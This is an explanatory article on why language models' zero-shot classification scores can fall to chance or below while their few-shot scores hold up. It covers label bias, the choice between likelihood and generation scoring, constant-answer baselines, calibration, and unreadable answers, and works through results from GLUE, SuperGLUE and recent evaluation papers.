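# Why zero-shot benchmark scores can collapse while few-shot scores hold: label bias, answer format and calibration in language model evaluation

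## How a language model gets a score on a classification benchmark

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In a classification benchmark, every answer is one of a few classes, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. A zero-shot prompt contains the test question, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of solved examples, called demonstrations, before the test question, usually 1 to 16. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but its score can differ greatly.

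Google's GLaM, a 1.2-trillion-parameter model described in 2021, was tested on CommitmentBank (CB), among other benchmarks. Each CB item gives a short text and a claim, and the model must decide whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) lists GLaM's score as 33.9% zero-shot and 73.2% with one demonstration. Picking one of the three classes at random gives 33.3%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that GLaM could not do the task without a solved example but could do it fairly well with one.

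The zero-shot figure is uncertain. Wei and colleagues took it from the GLaM paper, but the results table in *GLaM* (2021) lists 48.2% for the zero-shot test, with the same 73.2% for one demonstration. A few other zero-shot entries also differ (on RTE, another inference task, 68.8% against 67.9%), while the one-shot entries that can be compared on the harder ANLI inference sets match exactly. A revision of the zero-shot results between versions of the GLaM paper therefore seems more likely than an error in copying one cell. The gap between zero-shot and one-shot is 39 points using Wei and colleagues' figure and 25 using the one in *GLaM*, so it needs explaining either way.

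A better baseline for CB than 33.3% is 50%, the score a program would get on the development set by always answering "contradiction". Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, count 28 contradictions, 23 entailments and 5 neutral items in that set, which has public labels and is the part researchers usually test on. The lower figure for GLaM's zero-shot score corresponds to 19 correct items and the higher to 27, both below the program's 28. GPT-3 (46.4%) and LaMDA-PT (42.9%), two other large models of the period, also score below 50% in Wei and colleagues' table.

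### The tasks

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. In SST-2, the system classifies the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. In MRPC and QQP, it judges whether two texts are equivalent in meaning; MRPC uses sentences from online news, and QQP uses questions from the website Quora. RTE and MNLI are inference tasks like CB, in which the system gets a premise and a hypothesis. RTE has two labels, entailment and not entailment, and MNLI divides the second into contradiction and neutral.

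By early July 2019, the best system already scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated human score of 87.1, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) in *SuperGLUE*. The paper introduced a replacement, also called SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks, including CB and RTE, the latter carried over from GLUE.

Neither benchmark is very informative about the strongest models any more. Researchers now use them mainly to test small models and base models (trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions), and to compare a model before and after a modification. *EmbBERT* (2025) uses GLUE to test models that fit in under 2 MB of memory. *Expert Pyramid Tuning* (2026) uses it to evaluate an efficient fine-tuning method, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fine-tunes a separate model on each of five GLUE tasks.

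GLUE was designed with fine-tuning in mind. A fine-tuned classifier typically has one output per class, and training on thousands of examples ties each output to its class. A prompted language model produces only probabilities over text, so the evaluator has to decide how to turn them into a class.

### One review, from dataset to score

Each item in SST-2 is a sentence with a label, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, according to the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The first sentence in the development set is "it 's a charming and often affecting journey ." and its label is 1.

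The experimenter first needs a template, the fixed text and layout that surround each item. A plain one for SST-2 puts "Review:" before the sentence and ends with "Sentiment:" on the next line. The digits 0 and 1 are uninformative labels for a model that continues text, so the experimenter also picks label words (often called verbalizers), here "negative" and "positive". Templates and label words vary between papers. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) puts only "sst2 sentence:" before the review, and its label words for CoLA are "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

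With the template filled in, the zero-shot prompt for this review is:

> Review: it 's a charming and often affecting journey .
> Sentiment:

The model now assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. LaMDA-PT's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. In an invented example, "negative" gets 0.04 and "positive" gets 0.03. The other 0.93 is spread over everything else that might follow, such as "good", a line break or a star rating.

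Under likelihood scoring, the scorer ignores that 0.93. It looks only at the allowed label words and takes whichever has the highest probability:

predicted label = the label word *y* that maximizes P(*y* | prompt)

Here the most probable label is "negative", so the item counts as wrong. If a label word spans several tokens, the scorer multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Wei and colleagues call this method rank classification. One weakness they point out is that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves less for the exact word "yes".

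In generation scoring, the model writes freely after "Sentiment:", and a program searches the text for an allowed label. If the model writes "positive", the item is correct. If it writes "a lovely film, four stars", a person would understand the answer, but a simple program finds neither label word and normally marks the item wrong. The invalid-answer rate is the share of outputs in which the program finds no allowed label. Likelihood scoring has no equivalent, since it always selects one of the label words.

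Likelihood scoring and generation scoring can give different results for the same model on the same prompt. With likelihood scoring, a model that strongly favors one label word scores about the same as a constant answer. With generation scoring, the score can fall to zero. The GLaM results table lists zero-shot scores of 0.0% for GPT-3 and 50.3% for GLaM on WiC, a two-class SuperGLUE task about word senses. A system that always picked an allowed label would have to get all 638 development items wrong to score 0.0%. Something in the prompt or the scoring is a more likely cause than GPT-3's ability to distinguish word senses.

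The few-shot version of the prompt changes only what comes before the test item. A dataset on Hugging Face pairs this same review with solved items from the SST-2 training set, and two of them are enough to show the layout:

> Review: a solid pedigree
> Sentiment: positive
> Review: an unremittingly ugly movie
> Sentiment: negative
> Review: it 's a charming and often affecting journey .
> Sentiment:

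The scorer then does exactly what it did before. But the prompt now contains both label words, each in the position where the answer belongs. It also contains an order and a mix of labels that the experimenter chose, on purpose or not. (The dataset's own selection for this review has three negative demonstrations and one positive.)

The scorer repeats these steps for each of the 872 reviews in the development set, and accuracy is the percentage it marks correct. One review changes accuracy by about 0.11 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for one item in CB, which has only 56.

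### What a constant answer scores

The constant-answer baseline is the score of a system that gives every item the same label. Calculating it requires only the class shares of the split being scored, which is nearly always the development set because the official test labels are hidden. *EmbBERT* uses the development set as its test set for this reason, and GLaM's scores also come mainly from development sets.

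SST-2 has 444 positive sentences and 428 negative ones, according to a Stanford course handout. A model that always answers "positive" therefore scores 444/872, or 50.92%, and one that always answers "negative" scores 49.08%. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives the development-set shares for the other GLUE tasks below, and the CB row is calculated from Jiang and de Marneffe's counts.

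| Task | Development items | Class shares | What a constant answer scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 50.92% positive, 49.08% negative | accuracy 50.92% or 49.08% |
| RTE | 277 | 52.7%, 47.3% | accuracy 52.7% or 47.3% |
| MRPC | 408 | 68.4% equivalent, 31.6% not | "yes": accuracy 68.4%, F1 0.81; "no": accuracy 31.6%, F1 0 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 63.2% not equivalent, 36.8% equivalent | "no": accuracy 63.2%, F1 0; "yes": accuracy 36.8%, F1 0.54 |
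| CoLA | 1,043 | 69.1% acceptable, 30.9% not | Matthews correlation 0 for both |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | 35.5%, 31.8%, 32.7% | accuracy 35.5%, 31.8% or 32.7% |
| CB | 56 | 50.0% contradiction, 41.1% entailment, 8.9% neutral | accuracy 50.0%, 41.1% or 8.9% |

The F1 column gives the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" items that the system finds). Wang and colleagues added it to accuracy for MRPC and QQP because the classes in those datasets are imbalanced. But a system can still get a respectable F1 without reading the sentences. If it always answers "yes" on MRPC, it has a precision of 0.684 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.684 × 1 / (0.684 + 1), or 0.81.

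The Matthews correlation, which GLUE uses for CoLA, does much better on this count. With TP and TN for the correct "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

and runs from −1 to 1. If the system always answers "acceptable", TN and FN are both zero and so is the numerator. The denominator is zero as well, and by convention the result is 0. The opposite constant answer also gives 0. In plain accuracy the two would sit at 69.1% and 30.9%.

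Published tables often compare scores with random guessing rather than with a constant answer. On MRPC, LaMDA-PT scores 53.7% zero-shot and 64.0% with five demonstrations, both below the 68.4% from always answering "yes". Wei and colleagues list random guessing at 50.0%, which makes the two scores look like a small ability that grows with examples. The guessing figure also differs between papers. For CB, Wei and colleagues give 33.3%, while *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives 50.0%, which is also the score from always answering "contradiction" on the development set.

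SST-2 is a cleaner test because its classes are nearly even. LaMDA-PT scores 51.0% on it zero-shot and 92.3% with five demonstrations. If the 51.0% comes from the 872 development reviews, the model got 445 right, one more than it would by always answering "positive". Random guessing would score about the same, so accuracy alone can't show whether the model gave a constant answer, but the count of each predicted label would.

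On an unbalanced task, the same ambiguity can look like a dramatic change in the model. Suppose a system answers "no" to every QQP pair, and a small modification makes it answer "yes" to every pair instead. Its accuracy drops 26 points, from 63.2% to 36.8%, even though neither version's answers depend on the questions. But its F1 rises from 0 to 0.54. GLUE averages the two metrics for its task score, so that score rises from 31.6 to 45.3.

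### Two senses of calibration

Label bias is a model's tendency to favor some labels regardless of the input. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer every time. The usual remedy is label calibration, which adjusts the label scores to remove the bias. In machine learning, "calibration" more often means confidence calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

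A model can have well-calibrated confidence and still be useless. One that gives "positive" a probability of 51% on every SST-2 review always answers "positive" and is right 50.92% of the time. Its confidence almost exactly matches its accuracy, but its label bias is total. Label calibration wouldn't help, because removing the constant preference still leaves the same probabilities for every review. It can help only a model whose probabilities shift with the review, but not by enough to change which label word is more probable.

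## A preference for one label can push accuracy down to chance

Label bias can hide what a model knows about a task without removing it. To see how, treat the bias as a constant added to the model's label scores. In a two-class task such as SST-2, the score of a review *x* is the log-odds between the two label words:

s(x) = log P("positive" | x) − log P("negative" | x)

Likelihood scoring selects "positive" if the score is above 0 and "negative" if it is below. A biased model's score is s(x) + b, where b is the same for every review.

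Suppose an unbiased model's scores for positive reviews follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for negative reviews follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it gets 84% right. If 3 is added to every score, positive reviews have a mean score of 4, and nearly all stay above 0. But negative reviews have a mean score of 2, and only 2.3% of them fall below 0, so accuracy drops to 51%.

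AUC stays at 92% in this example. It is the probability that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one, and adding 3 to both scores doesn't change the difference between them.

| Constant added | Share answered "positive" | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | 92% | 58% | 92% |
| 3 | 99% | 51% | 92% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% | 92% |

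Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, so the information in that order survives. An evaluator who knew b could recover the 84% accuracy by moving the decision threshold from 0 to 3. The evaluator would then choose "positive" only when it had at least 95% of the two words' combined probability, instead of 50%.

By contrast, a model that can't tell good reviews from bad ones at all has the same distribution of scores for both classes, so its accuracy and AUC are both 50%, and no threshold improves its accuracy. LaMDA-PT's zero-shot score of 51.0% on SST-2 could have come from this model or from the biased one.

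*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from GPT-3. On one SST-2 prompt, the model gave "positive" a high probability for most reviews, including many negative ones, so the usual threshold of 0.5 produced frequent false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.68 would bring validation accuracy to 94%. That is a shift of only about 0.75 in log-odds, compared with 3 in the invented example. Finding the best threshold required the correct answers, so the 94% measures how much information the scores contained. An evaluator without labels might not find that threshold.

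### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long separated these two quantities in people's yes-or-no judgments. In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by their standard deviation. The criterion (c) measures, in the same units, how far the threshold is from the point halfway between those averages. Both come from two numbers: the hit rate H, which is the share of true "yes" items that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of true "no" items that get one. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

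d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

In the invented example, d′ is 2 both before and after the shift, while c moves from 0 to −3.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether a request needs a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most requests, including many where it shouldn't have. The models separated the two kinds of request about equally well but had opposite biases.

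*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out a limit of the threshold-shift model. Adding a constant to the scores can push accuracy to chance, but it can't push AUC below 0.5. If the AUC is well below 0.5, the scores rank the items in the wrong order, and no threshold will fix that. In a pilot test, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and how confident they were. All four strongly favored "human", and none labeled more than 16% of the AI-written messages correctly with any prompt. Ranking the messages by confidence gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, but only between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Label bias could therefore be most of the problem for Claude Opus 4.6, but it can't be the whole problem for GPT-5.4-mini.

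### Common words win before the model reads anything

A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations to bias the answer, so the bias must come from the model, the template and the label words. One source is how often the label words occur in ordinary text, which Zhao and colleagues call common token bias. When they tested GPT-3 zero-shot on DBPedia, a topic classification task with 14 equally common classes, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, how often GPT-3 chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the label's name appears in Google's word counts.

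That correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 14 classes, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves more than half of the variation between classes unexplained, so word frequency is probably one cause among several.

A more direct test is to remove the question and see which label the model still favors. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) did this with four sizes of GPT-3, keeping only a short piece of the template. On CB, all four scored 8.9%, the share of neutral items, so each favored the label for "neutral". On RTE, the smallest and largest models scored 47.3% and the two in between scored 52.7%. A model that gives the same answer to every RTE item gets one of these two scores, depending on the answer, so the favored label changed with size even within one model family.

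Restoring the question changed the answers a lot. With the full CB prompt, the four models scored between 33.9% and 51.8%, well above the 8.9% that a model would score by always answering "neutral". The preference measured without a question therefore adds to the effect of the input, as in the threshold-shift model, rather than replacing it.

### Words with the same meaning split the probability

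A second source is competition between different ways of saying the same thing, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the right option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving less for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" can win. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

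In a task with fixed labels, this can produce the constant described above. Suppose the exact word "positive" gets 5% of the probability that the model gives to all ways of calling a review good, and "negative" gets 20% of the probability for all ways of calling it bad. The log-odds of "positive" then shift by log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, which favors "negative". If those shares are the same for every review, the shift is a pure label bias and doesn't affect the AUC. If they vary from review to review, they also add noise, which lowers the AUC. Multiple-choice questions whose options differ from item to item have no common constant.

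Holtzman and colleagues tried to measure the effect of competing wordings with COPA, a dataset in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The usual method compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". They reversed the items so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each of the two causes. Both options were then scored on the same text, which removed the competition between wordings. In the usual format, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to −20. In the reversed format, the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 after the same change.

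Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do worse than scores that adjust for each answer's prior probability. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, reversing the items raised the average accuracy of raw scoring from 71.9% to 72.7%. Accuracy rose for four models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. They note that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the gain.

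Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter. They add up the probability of all the allowed answers. Whatever is left over is the most that synonyms could have taken. If the leftover is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, then even giving all of it to the runner-up wouldn't change the result:

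1 − (total probability of the allowed answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so competition can't have decided the answer. In the invented SST-2 review from the previous section, "negative" had 0.04 and "positive" had 0.03. That gap is only 0.01 and the remaining probability is 0.93, so synonyms could easily have decided the answer.

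Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Listing the options in the prompt and adding one solved example moved most of the probability onto the allowed answers. With two examples, competition from synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. But accuracy often didn't rise. Two base models, OPT 30B and the GPT-3 version called curie, were most accurate with the prompts that put the least probability on the allowed answers. So a low total probability on those answers shows only that synonyms might matter. All three benchmarks have different options for every question, and the effect of competition may be larger with fixed label words.

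### Longer labels lose

Labels with more tokens also tend to score lower, because a label's score is the product of its token probabilities, all of them below 1. This is a risk in GLUE too. If a model's tokenizer keeps the CoLA label "acceptable" whole but splits "unacceptable" into pieces, the scoring tends to favor "acceptable".

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) measured this on eight datasets with longer labels. With raw probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B chose the shortest labels more than three times as often as they were correct. In one example, a reviewer writes that a product completely changed their life for the better. The correct label is "very positive", but the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.86 and "very positive" only 0.13.

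A common remedy is to average over the tokens, taking the nth root of the product of the token probabilities for a label with n tokens. This creates a new bias toward labels whose later tokens are easy to guess. After "Business &", the token "Finance" is almost certain, so the average for "Business & Finance" is high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a long, famous passage unrelated to the task, as a sixth label in the product review example. Under averaging, it scored highest, at 0.41, just ahead of "positive" at 0.39.

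Neither rule is reliable in general. The zero-shot scores below are macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, on two topic classification datasets.

| Model | AG News, raw | AG News, averaged | Yahoo, raw | Yahoo, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5 | 22.1 | 15.9 | 37.4 |

Averaging lowers the 8B model's score by 41 points on one dataset and raises it by 20 on the other. The 70B model has almost the same pattern, so size didn't help much here.

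Label length and word frequency are overlapping causes. Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so a label with many tokens is usually also rare. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this may be why averaging often works, because the number of tokens is a rough estimate of how improbable the label was to begin with.

### Two ways to measure label bias

Accuracy doesn't measure bias directly, so Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use two other measures. BiasScore looks at probabilities. For each label y, take the average probability p̄(y) that the model gives it, first within each true class and then across the classes, so that an unbalanced test set doesn't distort the result. With K labels,

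BiasScore = ½ Σ | p̄(y) − 1/K |

It is 0 if all labels get the same average probability. With two labels, it is how far the average for either label is from 50%.

The second measure, the relative standard deviation of per-class accuracy (RSD), looks at which answers are right. If acc₁ to acc_K are the accuracies on the items of each class, and acc is the overall accuracy,

RSD = √[ (1/K) Σ (accᵢ − acc)² ] / acc

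Take the invented model with a shift of 3 and give it 100 positive and 100 negative reviews:

| | Answered "positive" | Answered "negative" | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive reviews | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 negative reviews | 98 | 2 | 0.02 |

Overall accuracy is 0.51 and each class's accuracy differs from it by 0.49, so the RSD is 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. Without the shift, both classes have an accuracy of 0.84 and the RSD is 0. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced task with K classes has an RSD of √(K − 1), which is 1 for two classes, 1.41 for three and 1.73 for four. The BiasScore of the shifted model is 0.41.

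BiasScore and RSD can disagree. A model that assigns "positive" a probability of 55% on every review has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it always answers "positive", so its RSD is 1. Another model might assign "positive" 99% on every favorable review and 45% on every unfavorable one. All its answers are right and its RSD is 0, yet its BiasScore is 0.22. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures, since a bias that changes no answers here could cause errors on harder items.

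### Label bias across 279 tasks

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. They tested ten models: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Every prompt included the task's instructions and between 0 and 16 demonstrations.

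With zero or two demonstrations, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of 0.6 or more, and the base versions were around 0.9. Of the 279 tasks, 197 have two classes, and a model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class task has an RSD of 1. So on a typical task, the base models got one class mostly right and another mostly wrong. With eight demonstrations, RSD fell to around 0.4 for the better models, and adding more helped little. BiasScore ranged from about 0.25 with no demonstrations to about 0.05 in the best case. The other model families showed similar trends.

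Part of the bias comes from the meaning of the label words. On 18 tasks whose labels are interchangeable, such as A, B, C and D, the models were usually less biased, especially with few or no demonstrations. But their RSD stayed fairly high, so replacing meaningful words with letters reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Instruction tuning moved the two measures in opposite directions. These are the averages with eight demonstrations, with the base model first and the instruction-tuned version second:

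| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.077 → 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.088 → 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.064 → 0.085 |

The tuned models' accuracy was more even across classes, but their average probabilities were further from equal. Reif and Schwartz think that tuning makes a model more confident on some classes than on others. Greater confidence on all classes could also have this effect. In the example with a shift of 1, BiasScore is 0.17. Multiplying every score by a large number moves all probabilities close to 0 or 1 and raises BiasScore to 0.24, even though no answer changes. RSD is therefore more relevant than BiasScore for explaining low accuracy. The Llama-2 comparison probably makes the tuned models look somewhat better than they are, because their training data included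 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions.

### Newer models

These models date from 2023 or earlier, but the problem persists. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) used generation scoring to test whether models could detect anomalies in short stretches of computer logs, exactly half of which contained one. In the zero-shot setting, Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) answered "anomaly" on 99.3%, 98.7% and 100% of the items in three of the four datasets, and its accuracy on those three was between 50.0% and 50.7%. Its F1 was at least 0.67, the score a model would get on a balanced set by always answering "anomaly".

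Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 looked unbiased overall, with "anomaly" on 51.8% of all items. But that average hid large biases in both directions:

| Dataset | Claude Haiku 4.5, share answered "anomaly" | Llama 3.1 70B, share answered "anomaly" |
|---|---|---|
| BGL | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Thunderbird | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| HDFS | 11.3% | 39.3% |
| OpenStack | 18.0% | 16.0% |

The two models come from different companies but lean the same way on every dataset. Common token bias for the word "anomaly" can't explain that, since the word is the same throughout. Something about the logs seems to matter, although Patel and colleagues ran these two models only once.

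A model may answer "no" too often because it favors the word "no" or because it requires too much evidence to endorse a choice. Dong and colleagues separated these explanations with a test that describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Most models answered "yes" too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question and asked, for instance, whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that favors the word "no" now leans toward using the tool, while one that requires too much evidence to endorse using it still leans against it.

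The test covered 16 models. In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference for "no" measured 3 to 4 points on a scale where the evidence runs only from −3 to +3. Without that preference, their thresholds were within a point of the correct place. The other twelve models still leaned against using the tool after the word preference was removed. Both biases act as a constant in the threshold-shift model, but changing the label words should help only with the word preference.

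In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families on balanced datasets, mostly with an instruction and two demonstrations in the prompt. The models leaned moderately toward "No" on yes-or-no questions. On the inference tasks SNLI and MNLI, where the allowed answers were 0, 1 and 2, they leaned strongly toward 1. The two demonstrations had the answers 0 and 2, so the models weren't just copying those answers. Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased.

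The clearest case of hidden ability was Llama 3.1 8B on bAbI, a set of simple reading comprehension questions. The base model scored 59.0% and gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the constant from 100 labeled items and subtracted it, which raised accuracy to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.6% without correction, so almost all of the base model's apparent disadvantage on this task was label bias.

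The same correction helped much less on other tasks. It raised the base model's accuracy by 5.4 points on SNLI, from 49.0%, and by 9.9 points on MNLI, from 49.2%. On the four subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark where the bias was already small, accuracy changed by less than a point. A biased model's low score can therefore be due mostly to bias or mostly to inability, and you can't tell which from the size of the bias alone.

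The constant also seems specific to each combination of model, dataset and prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one model's constant to another model in the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of cases. It did so in 10% of cases when they changed the prompt, and in 22% when they changed the dataset.

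## Correct answers that the scorer cannot read

Unreadable answers in generation scoring can pull a model's accuracy on SST-2 much below 50%, which label bias alone can't do. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2 using ten short prompts with no solved examples. Its average accuracy was 4.1% with generation scoring and 69.2% with likelihood scoring on the same prompts.

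If unreadable answers count as wrong,

accuracy = (1 − invalid-answer rate) × accuracy on the readable answers

The paper gives no invalid-answer rate for this test, but the formula puts a limit on it. If at least half of the readable answers were right, at most about 8% of the outputs were readable.

Other scores far below chance may have the same cause. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists a zero-shot score of 13.0% for Qwen-2-7B on SUBJ, where the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective. Two methods that adjust the model's attention weights raised this to 57.0% and 54.4%. If most of the original answers were invalid, the methods could have gained more than 40 points by making the answers readable, even if those answers were little more accurate than random guesses.

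### How a written answer gets lost

One of Pecher and colleagues' prompts consists of the review and the words "All in all, the film was", with no mention of the labels. A base model continues the text, so it may go on describing the plot or write a synonym such as "great" instead of "positive".

A model that starts by summarizing the review can hit the output limit (50 tokens in this experiment) before it reaches a label such as "positive". Tasks that need long reasoning have a similar problem. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a Qwen model ended 49 of 450 outputs without a final answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, but none of 450 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test.

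Outputs can also contain two labels, and Pecher and colleagues' program treated these as invalid. It would assign no label to "The opening is negative, but the review is positive overall", although a person would read that answer as positive. A program that took the first label it found would record "negative", and this mistake wouldn't count towards the invalid-answer rate.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) describes other kinds of invalid output that occur when models sort security threats into categories. Some answers named a category outside the allowed set, and others gave an explanation that contradicted the label. Invalid answers were more common with smaller models and when prompts lacked the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

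Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (*BERT-as-a-Judge*, 2026) asked 36 open instruction-tuned models to end each zero-shot response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then measured each model's rate of invalid answers. On MMLU, every model with at least 4 billion parameters had a rate of 2.6% or less. Rates for smaller models varied widely, from 0.1% for Qwen3 0.6B to 97.6% for a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters. EuroLLM 1.7B had a rate of 94.1%.

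A low invalid-answer rate doesn't guarantee a fair score, though. Qwen3 32B had a rate of only 0.1% on MMLU, but across the multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching scored it 23.8 points lower than a language model did when judging the same answers. Almost all of that gap arose after the program had extracted an answer. For example, an exact comparison can reject "B) Paris" if the answer key has only "B".

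Papers also differ in how they score unreadable answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers on a balanced two-class task are readable, and 90% of those are right. Counting the unreadable ones as wrong gives an accuracy of 54%, leaving them out gives 90%, and replacing each with a random label gives 74% on average. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) counts unreadable answers as wrong, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, and *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random answer when its extraction rules fail.

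The choice hardly affects the comparison of API and chatbot scores, because a language model backed up by pattern matching could read 99.9% of about 102,000 answers. It matters much more in *CAVEWOMAN*, which tests recent models on compressed language. In 45 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, the scoring program could read fewer than 95% of the answers without compression. The lowest figure was 3.7%, for Anthropic's Sonnet on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Compression then appeared to raise Sonnet's accuracy by 5 points, largely because the program could read more of the shorter answers.

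### Ten bare prompts and ten with instructions

Pecher and colleagues tested how much of language models' sensitivity to wording comes from prompts that never state the task. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B on SST-2, MMLU and AG News, which has four news topics. For each task they wrote ten bare prompts, like the one about the film, and ten that described the task and listed the labels. One SST-2 instruction begins "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive." They also ran a version with two demonstrations per class.

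These are the average generation scores of the base models:

| Model | Task | Bare prompts | Bare prompts with demonstrations | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SST-2 | 4.1% | 42.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AG News | 3.5% | 74.3% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SST-2 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AG News | 2.6% | 37.8% | 33.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | SST-2 | 3.2% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
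| Llama 2 13B | AG News | 1.0% | 43.8% | 38.5% |

On AG News, eight solved examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 3.5% to 74.3% without any description of the task. Examples were less reliable on SST-2, where the same model averaged 42.7% with a standard deviation of 31.9 points across the ten prompts. They must have raised the score a lot on some prompts and done little on others.

Instructions usually helped too, but Llama 2 13B scored 0.2% on SST-2 with instructions, lower than with bare prompts. Instruction tuning didn't make up for a bare prompt. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.2% on SST-2 with bare prompts and 91.3% with instructions.

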